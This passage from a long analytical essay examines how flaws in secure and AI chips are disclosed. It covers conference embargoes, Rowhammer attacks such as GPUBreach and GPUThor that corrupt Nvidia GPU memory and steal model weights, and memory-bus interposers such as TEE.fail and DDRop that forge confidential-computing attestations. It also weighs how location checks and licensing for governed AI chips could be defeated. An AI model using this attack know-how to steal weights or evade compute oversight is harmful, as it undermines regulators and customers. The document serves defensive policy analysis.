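| ACM CCS 2026, second round | 29 April 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 200 |
| IEEE S&P 2026, second round | 13 November 2025 | 18 May 2026 at the latest | At most 186 |
| USENIX Security 2027, first round | 25 August 2026 | Soon after 14 January 2027 | Just over 142 |
| USENIX Security 2027, first round with an embargo | 25 August 2026 | 11 August 2027 | 351 |
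| USENIX Security 2027, second round | 26 January 2027 | 11 August 2027 | 197 |

Most of these periods are much longer than Project Zero's 90 days, and the shortest is about four times the 30 days that Project Zero will allow from 2028. Academic publishing is slow enough that a vendor usually gets a long embargo without asking for one. The embargo can last nearly a year at USENIX, which lets authors delay the release of an accepted paper until the first day of the conference.

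A rejection makes the wait longer. Suppose authors tell a vendor about a flaw on 25 August 2026, submit to USENIX the same day, and learn on 3 December that their paper was rejected. USENIX doesn't allow them to resubmit in the second round. If they submit to TCHES on 15 January 2027 and the reviewers ask for minor changes at most, the paper appears around the middle of May, about 260 days after they told the vendor. The vendor may have finished its repair long before then, in which case the authors are withholding the flaw from users for the sake of a publication.

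IEEE S&P and USENIX let authors report flaws to vendors and post preprints during peer review, and TCHES also allows preprints. However, IEEE S&P asks authors not to advertise their results widely during review. This is hard when a flaw affects millions of devices, because announcing it is likely to attract attention. Authors can ask the chairs for an exception.

A vendor may need more time than the publication schedule allows. TCHES lets authors withdraw a paper before the decision only in exceptional cases, such as a severe technical error, and ACM CCS forbids withdrawal until the committee has decided. Authors therefore do best to agree on a disclosure date with the vendor before they submit.

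### Reviewing a paper under embargo

When a paper on an embargoed vulnerability goes to review, several people the vendor didn't choose learn about the vulnerability. All four venues require reviewers to keep submissions confidential. ACM CCS also forbids reviewers from pasting any part of a paper into a public AI tool, since the provider might keep the text. USENIX lets its chairs share submissions with the chairs of other conferences to catch duplicate submissions.

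Some reviewers work in the industry. The CHES 2026 committee includes Roche and employees of NXP, Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Intel and TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory that tested the Infineon chips certified in April 2026. The IEEE S&P committee for 2027 has members from Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm. They know how real chips work and can notice mistakes that a university reviewer might miss.

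Reviewers who work for chipmakers or evaluation labs can also learn of flaws that they aren't allowed to tell their employers about before publication. The automatic conflicts of interest at CHES concern a reviewer's ties to the authors, such as a shared employer within the past two years. That list doesn't cover an Infineon employee who receives a paper about an Infineon chip, but the employee has to declare anything that might cause bias, and the editors would presumably pick somebody else. An NXP employee could more easily end up reviewing the same paper. If that reviewer suspects that NXP's chips have the flaw too, the confidentiality rule at TCHES forbids telling anyone at NXP before the paper comes out. An evaluator who reviews for CHES would likewise have to keep quiet at work about an attack that could affect chips they are testing.

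### What authors leave out

Authors often withhold their attack code. The conferences ACM CCS and USENIX expect authors to share their code and data but make exceptions, for example when release could help attackers. For 2026, USENIX exempted attacks that people might misuse "before defenses are deployed". If a flaw can't be patched, that exemption could be permanent. For 2027, USENIX also accepts a non-disclosure agreement as a reason for withholding the material even from reviewers, so somebody who signed one to get a chip's documentation can publish a result that no reviewer could rerun. ACM CCS suggests sharing a partial or redacted version as a compromise.

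Some papers on physical attacks also don't name the chip and describe it only as, for example, a certified smart card. The authors may have signed an agreement, received a letter from a lawyer, or decided that naming an unpatchable product would do more harm than good. Other researchers can still learn from the method, but bank card owners can't tell whether the paper is about their card. USENIX's instruction that authors state whom they notified comes closest to requiring them to name the chip.

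Details of sample preparation are the most easily left out of a paper. An attack may depend on how the team removed the packaging without killing the chip, where it placed the probe and how many chips it ruined while practising. CHES normally limits a paper to 20 pages including appendices, and reviewers are more interested in the mathematics. A team may also prefer to keep its techniques private. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs CHES, has a committee that checks shared material. According to IACR's *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems 2026*, the committee checks whether the material is documented, complete and reusable, and whether the software runs. Authors can upload software and recorded measurements, but not the manual skill used to prepare the chip.

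### Counting the attacks on real products

A count of one year's CHES papers would show how much of the specialist literature concerns chips that people can buy. The rule for classifying papers would have to be strict, because many are borderline. The rule used here has four questions, and the second and third apply only to papers that pass the first.

| Question | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|
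| Does the paper attack a commercial product? | The experiment used a chip or device on sale, running the vendor's own code or circuits | The authors attacked their own code on a development board, or a simulation |
| Does it name the product? | A reader could order the same model | "A commercial smart card" |
| Do the authors report telling the vendor? | They state that they told the vendor or a coordinator before publication | They only promise to do so |
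| Did they use an invasive method? | They read or altered the chip's circuits directly | They removed packaging only to bring a probe or laser closer |

Titles aren't enough for such a count. The first four papers in dblp's index of the journal, *IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems, Volume 2024*, are a protected hardware design for a new encryption method, a way to amplify power measurements, a sensor for voltage changes inside an FPGA, and a method for writing fast code that others can check. None of the titles mentions a product, and four papers are too few to represent a year. The IACR list of papers with shared material would be a worse starting point, since authors who attack products have the best reasons not to share. Any percentage would be a guess until somebody reads every paper in the volume.

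A CHES count would miss the studies of Megamos Crypto, Starbleed and Nvidia's memory. All three score yes on the first three questions and no on the fourth, but the Megamos Crypto and Starbleed papers appeared at USENIX Security and the Nvidia paper at ACM CCS. A low figure could mean that authors take their product attacks to the larger conferences. A high share of authors who notified the vendor would be encouraging, but it would exclude anyone who broke a chip and never wrote a paper.

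### Five filters

Before a weakness in a secure chip reaches print, it has to get past at least five obstacles.

Vendors sell many secure chips only to customers who sign an agreement, so academics mostly study chips anyone can buy. Even researchers who can use a chip may not control its settings. Lin and colleagues tested four models of Nvidia card, but they could use three of them only through a cloud provider, which didn't let them turn on error correction. They could only estimate how the most vulnerable model would behave with error correction on.

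A university group can buy the equipment for many side-channel and fault attacks, but the ion-beam instruments used in serious invasive work cost far more and need trained operators. The public record is therefore likely to cover side channels more thoroughly than the invasive attacks that a rich and patient opponent would choose. A shortage of papers on invasive attacks is weak evidence that chips resist them.

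IEEE S&P and ACM CCS also ask for novel contributions, so a team that successfully applies a known attack to another chip may have nothing that a committee would accept. USENIX's 2026 call invited papers that repeated earlier work to confirm or refute it, but its 2027 call dropped the category. NCC Group published its reproduction of EUCLEAK as a company article. A team that tries for a year and fails to break a chip has even less to publish, although buyers would like to know about the result. Readers of the public record therefore can't tell which chips withstood an attack and which ones nobody tried to break.

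Evaluation laboratories probably examine more secure chips than all universities combined, but their contracts prevent them from publishing the results. Some of their staff are active in the CHES community, so their methods circulate even when the findings stay confidential.

States also keep some findings out of the public record. An intelligence agency that can read the contents of a widely used chip gains nothing by publishing its method, and a forensic laboratory that opens phones for the police wants its technique to keep working. China's rules on sharing flaws abroad would probably also stop a Chinese team from submitting an attack on an unpatched flaw to a foreign conference. IEEE S&P makes authors responsible for obtaining any clearance they need to publish.

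Legal threats can also keep research out of the public record. They delayed the Megamos Crypto paper by two years, and nobody knows how many other papers researchers abandoned before a court was involved.

### What five quiet years are worth

Vendors and buyers often say that a chip has been on sale for years and nobody has broken it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that a break would have become public. The figures below are invented for illustration.

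Let p be the chance that a chip is breakable, and let d be the chance that, if it is, somebody publicly breaks it within five years. Five quiet years can happen in two ways. Either the chip is breakable and nobody published, which has probability p(1 − d), or it isn't breakable, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that the chip is breakable after five quiet years is the first of these divided by their sum:

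P(breakable after five quiet years) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 0.5. If d is 0.2, the figure falls only to 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so a buyer learns very little from the silence. If open testing raises d to 0.8, the figure falls to 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, after the same five years.

If the chance of a public break stays the same in every five-year period, it would take about 36 years without a break to reach 0.17 at the lower rate, and few chips stay on sale that long.

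The filters determine d, which is roughly the chance that a capable team tries the chip, times the chance that the team finds the flaw, times the chance that it publishes. This table starts from values that multiply to 0.2 and then removes some of the obstacles.

| Team tries | Team finds the flaw | Team publishes | d | Chance breakable after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
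| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With these numbers, removing every restriction on publication would hardly help, because teams find flaws in so few of the breakable chips. Having a team test every chip would help more, but the large improvement comes only when the teams also have the access, money and time to find the flaws. The ranking would change if laboratories and agencies already find most flaws, since restrictions on publication would then be the main obstacle. Nobody outside those organisations knows whether they do.

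Publishing failed attempts to find flaws would also help. If a team with an even chance of finding any flaw promised in advance to publish its result either way, and then found nothing, the probability that the chip has a flaw would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. That is a larger drop than five years without a published flaw would produce. Such a paper would need a conference committee willing to accept a negative result and a vendor willing to let the team announce the test beforehand.

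### Attacks that work only in the laboratory

The record can also make chips look worse than they are. Conference committees favor attacks that work, and attacks work more easily under favorable conditions. Researchers may choose the chip's keys, run their own code on it to learn exactly when to measure, switch off a protection, or collect far more measurements than a thief could. These papers help designers, who want to know about a weakness before it becomes practical, but a buyer who reads only the abstract may conclude that the product is broken.

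Researchers publish more papers on chips they can buy cheaply and program freely. Ranking products by the number of published attacks would therefore favor vendors that sell only under agreement over those that make testing easy.

The conditions that limit a published attack are often temporary, though. Lin and colleagues recount that two of the earlier attacks on Nvidia's memory could take over a computer only if one of its memory protections was switched off, and that another then worked with the protection on. Error correction still stopped all of them. In about a year, the number of errors that attackers could cause on one model rose from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000, and error correction was no longer enough.

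An attacker could remove some of these conditions with money or practice. Better equipment can replace a convenient measuring signal, and an attacker may be able to learn the leak on a similar chip, as Roche did. An attack that needs the victim's card for three weeks is harder for a thief, because the victim will cancel the card. That limit disappears when the attacker owns the chip, as with a games console, and can work on it for as long as necessary.

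## Flaws disclosed in AI chips and the servers around them

Most large AI models run on Nvidia GPUs, in servers whose main processors come from Intel or AMD. Companies rely on these chips to keep valuable secrets, though few people would class them with secure chips like those in bank cards. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, customers have used the protected modes of this hardware to train proprietary AI models, run confidential cryptocurrency transactions and protect encrypted chats.

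Since 2025, researchers have disclosed two kinds of attack on AI chips and the servers around them. The first causes errors in the memory of Nvidia's GPUs and requires only a program running on the GPU. Nvidia has responded with security notices and advice. The second requires someone to open the server and attach a device to the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD have replied that they never promised to stop such attacks.

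### Errors in Nvidia's graphics memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in tightly packed rows of cells. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. For more than a decade, researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computers to change data that their programs had no permission to access.

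In 2025, a group at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, to GPUs. The group tested its version, GPUHammer, on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and flipped enough bits in the stored weights of AI models to ruin their accuracy. Nvidia advised owners to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the card can repair any single flipped bit. This stopped the attack, but it can slow a card by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of its memory. The group later found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

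The group's next attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), was much more serious. It used bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, the records of which program may use which part of the memory. An ordinary program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers stole secret keys from one of Nvidia's encryption libraries and copied the weights of a language model. They also altered a single instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of some models from as much as 80 percent to zero. Finally, they took over the host computer, even with its IOMMU switched on, which restricts the parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.

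The researchers tested GPUBreach on the A6000 with error correction off. They told Nvidia about it on 11 November 2025, later told Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and went public on 3 April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two other teams, working independently of each other, had published similar attacks the day before. These attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, needed the IOMMU to be off, as it is by default on many computers.

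The table compares the attacks on the only card common to all of them. Lin and colleagues collected the counts for their paper on GPUThor, the most recent attack.

| Attack | Public | Bit flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | Defence that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer | 2 April 2026 | 758 | Error correction, or the IOMMU for the host computer |
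| GeForge | 2 April 2026 | 18 | Error correction, or the IOMMU for the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 3 April 2026 | 45 | Error correction |
| GPUThor | 25 August 2026 | 114,488 | None on this card |

Memory chips have a built-in defence that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. Attackers divert it with decoy rows, and earlier attacks on GPUs spent as much effort on the decoys as on the rows that mattered. GPUThor shows how to concentrate on the rows that mattered. It reports tests on four cards with GDDR6 memory, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A5000 had the most bit flips, about 377,000 per gigabyte.

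With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same 16-byte block. Error correction can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two without repairing them, but three can cause it to "correct" the data to a wrong value. When the card detects two flipped bits, it kills the programs running on it, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. The researchers took over the host computer this way with error correction on.

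Their failed attempts also caused errors that the A6000 couldn't repair, at a rate of about one an hour. Each error made the card unusable until somebody reset it. A card that has too many such errors reports itself as defective.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction on. But the researchers showed this only on the A6000, because they couldn't switch error correction on for the three cards they rented.

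Newer and more expensive memory has resisted these attacks better so far. Nvidia saw no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e when it tried the same access patterns, and the researchers found none on GDDR7 or on HBM, the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs that train most large models. These results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the researchers had tuned their patterns to GDDR6, which itself looked fairly resistant until they found the right pattern. Nvidia suggested in its earlier notice on Rowhammer that several generations of its GPUs might be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. The Next Web also relays a report that the researchers say a takeover could still be possible on the A100, an older data-centre GPU. Nvidia hasn't confirmed or denied this.

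### How Nvidia handled the reports

Nvidia practises ordinary coordinated disclosure, which suits drivers and firmware because a vendor can patch them. It is less useful for a weakness in memory chips that no update can fix.

Nvidia told the GPUBreach researchers only that it might update its existing notice. This was partly reasonable, because the notice already advised switching on error correction, which stops GPUBreach. But owners who had left error correction off in 2025 were accepting the risk that somebody might damage a model, and by November Nvidia knew that they also risked losing control of the whole computer. Some of them would probably have accepted the slowdown from error correction if they had known this.

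Nvidia did more about GPUThor. It published a notice on 21 August, four days before the end of the embargo it had asked for. In it, Nvidia told owners to use error correction and the IOMMU together, monitor the card's error counts and restrict programs they don't trust. The researchers go further, advising against sharing one GPU between customers who don't trust each other and saying that owners should treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. They also held back their attack code and set its release for 15 November, which gave owners another 82 days after the embargo ended.

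The Next Web points out that cloud companies make money by sharing GPUs, so they have a reason to ignore the researchers' advice. Customers often can't change the settings on a rented card, as the researchers found with their own, so Nvidia's advice helps only if the cloud company acts on it. The researchers themselves told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Smaller companies that rent out the same cards would have had to wait for the notice, unless Nvidia warned them privately.

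### Devices on the memory bus

Cloud customers normally have to trust the company that runs the servers, because whoever controls a server's software can read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt the customer's part of the memory, so that even the operator's software sees only scrambled data. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it runs, which the customer can check remotely before sending any data. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, AMD's is called SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a version for its GPUs.

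The weak point is the memory, which in most servers sits on separate modules that plug into the mainboard. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket to observe or interfere with the traffic.

Two teams published such attacks in autumn 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observed the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampered with it. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the interposers cost between $50 and $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type.

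TEE.fail, which five of the seven WireTap researchers and one new colleague published on 28 October, did the same to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. It works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled value. The researchers matched scrambled values to the data behind them until they could recover the secret number in an ECDSA signature and, as with EUCLEAK, calculate the private key from it. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the attack worked even though the signing code had no timing leaks and an AMD feature meant to hide the scrambled data was on. CyberInsider put the cost of the equipment, some of it second-hand, at under $1,000.

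The keys they took included those that sign Intel's attestations. Nvidia's own chip had no flaw, but its confidential computing depends on the processor next to it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the customer needs a protected virtual machine on the processor to communicate safely with the GPU. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, the customer may send a model to an unprotected machine while every check appears to succeed. Much like Yubico with Infineon's library, Nvidia had promised its customers security that depended on another company's product.

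DDRop, an attack that researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published in September 2026, makes a server's memory ignore some of the processor's instructions to store new data. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) could read another customer's protected memory on Intel's TDX. They could also change the record of what software a virtual machine had started with, so a machine containing a backdoor passed attestation as a trusted one. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's processors, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

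The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 when bought in a batch for ten. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down to work with old laboratory equipment, which made them easier to notice (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). DDRop's board runs at full speed, and somebody can install it in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software.

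The researchers released the board design, firmware and attack code at once. This will help a dishonest technician who couldn't have designed the board. But cloud operators and governments, which have the best opportunity to use such a device, could probably have built their own.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD gave almost the same answer to all these reports. In its notice on TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD thanked the researchers for coordinating with it and wrote that it "does not plan to provide mitigations since physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel stated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

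AMD and Intel have several good reasons for excluding physical attacks from the threats these products are meant to stop. They had set that limit years before anyone broke the products. AMD cites a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Intel cites a 2021 document. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel explained that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't protect against tampering or the replay of old data.

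Excluding physical attacks also has a technical basis, and no vendor could truthfully promise to resist all of them. To detect when memory returns old data, a processor would have to keep track of the latest version of everything stored there. Cloud servers have so much memory that the designers left this guarantee out, and no software update can add it later. These attacks also require both control of the server's software and physical access to the machine, and large data centres have guards and cameras.

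Vendors can respond very differently to the same harm if the attacker doesn't need physical access to the server. In August 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that they made public the following April. It uses only software and, like DDRop, makes the hardware silently discard data it should have stored. It let a cloud operator read protected memory and forge attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, AMD gave Fabricked a CVE number and listed firmware updates for several generations of processors.

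This is consistent, since AMD had promised protection from the operator's software but not from physical tampering. It also means that which flaws in confidential computing enter the public record depends on how the attacker gets in. Intel told customers that it did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, so a company that scans CVE databases for flaws wouldn't find them. Intel does include TEE.fail in its numbered list of security bulletins.

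The effect on bounties is harder to observe. A team that builds an interposer has little reason to expect money from Intel or AMD, because the attack is out of scope. Being in scope doesn't guarantee a large bounty either. The only bounty the GPUBreach researchers reported was $600 from Google, which rents out Nvidia GPUs but doesn't make them.

### Embargoes with no repair coming

The next table shows how long vendors knew about each flaw before the public did. The dates for Battering RAM come from SecurityWeek, and the dates when vendors learned of TEE.fail come from Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. The table gives a range where only the month is known.

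| Flaw | Vendor and first report | Public | Days | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, February 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 214 to 241 | Out of scope; Intel suggested a setting on newer processors |
| TEE.fail | Intel, April 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 181 to 210 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Nvidia, June 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 120 to 149 | Acknowledged |
| TEE.fail | AMD, August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 58 to 88 | Out of scope, no mitigation planned |
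| Fabricked | AMD, August 2025 | April 2026 | 213 to 272 | CVE number and firmware updates |
| GPUBreach | Nvidia, 11 November 2025 | 3 April 2026 | 143 | Possible update to an earlier notice |
| GPUThor | Nvidia, 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 118 | New notice with advice |

The DDRop researchers told Intel and AMD in advance. Their paper is in the programme of ACM CCS 2026, which expects authors to tell vendors by the time they submit. The last submission date was 29 April, so the two companies probably had at least four and a half months' notice.

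The Battering RAM embargo lasted about as long as the one for Spectre and Meltdown, which gave dozens of engineers time to write repairs. The Battering RAM embargo ended with two notices explaining that there would be no repairs. AMD had less than three months to consider TEE.fail and Intel had about twice as long, and both also decided against repairs.

Some delay is still reasonable. A vendor has to check that an attack really needs physical access, because a version that works through software would be in scope and might need an urgent repair. Fabricked shows that this possibility isn't remote. The vendor may also want to warn large customers. Neither task seems to need seven months, and customers could have used that time to move their most sensitive work to machines in their own buildings, for instance, or to ask their cloud company who had access to its servers. TEE.fail also recommended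 software countermeasures, although these are likely to be expensive.

Overlapping embargoes can also make a vendor's advice misleading. When Battering RAM became public, Intel pointed customers to a stronger memory-protection mode on its newer Xeon processors. This was correct advice against Battering RAM, but four weeks later customers learned that the newer processors were vulnerable to TEE.fail, which Intel had known about since April. A customer who had bought new servers in between might feel badly treated, although Intel couldn't have warned them without breaking its agreement with the researchers. In 2026 DDRop weakened the advice further, because an attacker can still forge the attestation of their own virtual machine when the stronger mode is on.

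### What customers think they are buying

The researchers mainly object that customers assume they have more protection than the vendors promise. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) makes the same complaint. Nvidia, AMD and Intel assure customers that nobody can view or alter their data even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. That is true for software attacks, but the technical documents, which few buyers read, exclude physical attacks from this guarantee. Many buyers hear only that confidential computing protects their data "even from the cloud provider".

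De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who could install an interposer: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, anyone who handles the memory modules during shipping, and operators acting under government orders. KU Leuven (2025) made a similar point about Battering RAM and added that the attack leaves no trace. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters little to customers who trust the operator but worry about hackers or other customers on the same server. Customers who bought confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, however, lose most of the protection they paid for, since the operator owns the building. Any scheme that treats the machine's owner as the adversary would have the same problem.

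Even an honest operator with good guards can't fully solve the problem. An attacker who steals the attestation key from one genuine server, perhaps one they bought themselves, can use it to forge attestations for an unprotected machine anywhere in the world. Keysight makes the same point about how far the damage from one leaked key can spread. The customer's software will accept a forged attestation unless it also checks which server signed it.

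Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says operators can show which servers they control by identifying those servers' certificates during attestation. A customer could then reject any attestation from a server that isn't on the operator's list. This is a useful check against outsiders with a stolen key, and any AI company that sends its model weights to a rented server should use it. But the customer has to get the list from the operator and believe the operator's account of who can enter the building.

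Nvidia's customers are in the same position. Its confidential computing can't be more secure than the processor beside the GPU, whatever Nvidia's own threat model for the GPU covers, and the companies that make those processors have said which attacks they won't defend against. According to CyberInsider, the TEE.fail researchers also notified companies that run services on the affected hardware, so they seem to have recognised this.

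## How disclosure would work for governed AI chips

Confidential computing is weakest when the machine's owner is the attacker, and a governed AI chip would have to work in that situation. Governments would rely on the chip to show where it is, whether it may run or what it has computed, and its owner might gain a great deal by falsifying that information. Coordinated disclosure assumes that owners want flaws fixed, but the owner of a governed chip might not.

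### The proposals

A location check shows roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres from the server. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), these checks would let owners prove that they hadn't passed chips on to banned buyers, and could support narrower export controls.

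Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that vendors could add to existing chips with the right security features through a firmware update, possibly within a year. Firmware can have a single weak point that a skilled physical attacker could target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check the licence separately.

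The most ambitious idea is for the chip to produce a signed account of what it has been doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes an extra processor on the chip that can make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Aarne and Petrie think the technology would be most distinctive in international agreements.

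American policy groups have taken up the simpler versions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that export controls are a poor solution by themselves and that security features on the chips could help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of the paper lists recommendations including a coordinating group led by NIST, the US standards agency, and advance purchase commitments to reward chipmakers for better security. In December 2024, CNAS released a second paper, on hardware mechanisms that would make export controls easier to enforce against shell companies. RAND published a working paper on similar mechanisms the same year.

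These proposals make outside testing more important. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, calls it essential that nobody can bypass the check, even by "highly sophisticated physical tampering", without permanently disabling the chip. This standard is much higher than that of Common Criteria, which requires only that an attack be difficult enough. One published attack that bypassed the check and left the chip working would show that a design had failed to meet the memo's standard. A purchase commitment raises a similar problem, since a buyer who pays extra for security needs a way to measure it.

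### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. A House committee approved the House bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine.

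Support grew in November 2026 during a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already contained the act, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

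On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reported this the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources who said the text had changed little. The negotiators hadn't yet released the text and Congress hadn't passed it, but the act was very likely to become law.

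The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga filed that June, has softer wording than the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The final text may differ from both.

| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking location | Every exported chip must have a location check within 180 days | Within a year, the Commerce Department requires a mechanism, which could be site audits, company attestations or signals to a server |
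| Reporting tampering | Licence holders must "promptly report" credible evidence to the department | The department "may" require reports, and must allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism |
| Cost of defeating the mechanism at scale | Estimate due within a year | Estimate due within two years, then annually for three years |
| Disabling smuggled chips | The department must study ways to change how they work | Nothing in the text directs the department to require a kill switch |

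Neither version provides for bounties or independent attempts to break the mechanisms, specifies where researchers should report flaws, or protects those who report them. The House amendment does require the Commerce Department to consult hardware security experts and universities, and to support research such as better threat models where necessary. Consultation is useful, but it can't show a university whether a key can be extracted from a chip. The estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms would help outsiders most, but both versions let the department put parts of its report in a classified annex.

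The House wording could also leave some successful attacks unreported. It lets the department require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't reached a banned destination, including when there is evidence of tampering. If an attack fully succeeds, the mechanism keeps giving that confirmation, so only evidence of the tampering itself would lead to a report.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A small open-source program on the customer's servers sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). The Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations add cryptographic attestation. Anyone can check the program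 for errors, but a forger would care more about the keys inside the chips.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites. The company hasn't said how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### When the holder is the attacker

The owner of a login key normally has no reason to refuse a fix, but a smuggler won't install one that makes a chip reveal its location. Under offline licensing, the regulator would have some leverage because it could refuse to renew the licence of any chip still running the old firmware. With a location check alone, the regulator could only penalise the company, for instance by withholding future exports.

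The regulator also has no place in ordinary disclosure. It is neither the vendor nor a customer, and it may own no chips, but it is harmed when a chip's report is false. A treaty partner that relies on the same reports is even further from the vendor. When the vendor confidentially warns its customers, it may be alerting the attackers without telling the regulator or the treaty partner.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on their confidential computing from what they count as flaws, but the holder of a governed chip has time to take it apart. A vendor of governed chips that kept the same limits could reject most of the reports that matter to the regulator while following its published policy.

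Both the vendor and the regulator may prefer to keep a flaw quiet. Under the House amendment, the Commerce Department would consider whether chips with these mechanisms should qualify for looser export rules, so disclosing a flaw could cost the vendor sales and embarrass officials who had approved the chips. Neither version of the bill provides for secrecy orders, but a company that needs export licences would find it hard to refuse if the department asked it not to disclose.

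China's rules would also bar a Chinese laboratory from giving details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. It could tell Nvidia about a stolen key, but apparently not the Commerce Department. If the chip were Chinese and an American regulator relied on the chip's reports under a treaty, the vendor would have two days to tell the Chinese ministry, but the laboratory couldn't tell the regulator. A treaty would need an explicit exception to these rules.

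### One stolen key under four regimes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a European university group extracts the signing key from a governed AI chip. The vendor has sold 500,000 of these chips, and the flaw is in the silicon. Each chip signs its location and usage reports with its own key, and the chip keeps working after the attack. Extracting the first key took the group months, but each further key takes a few days.

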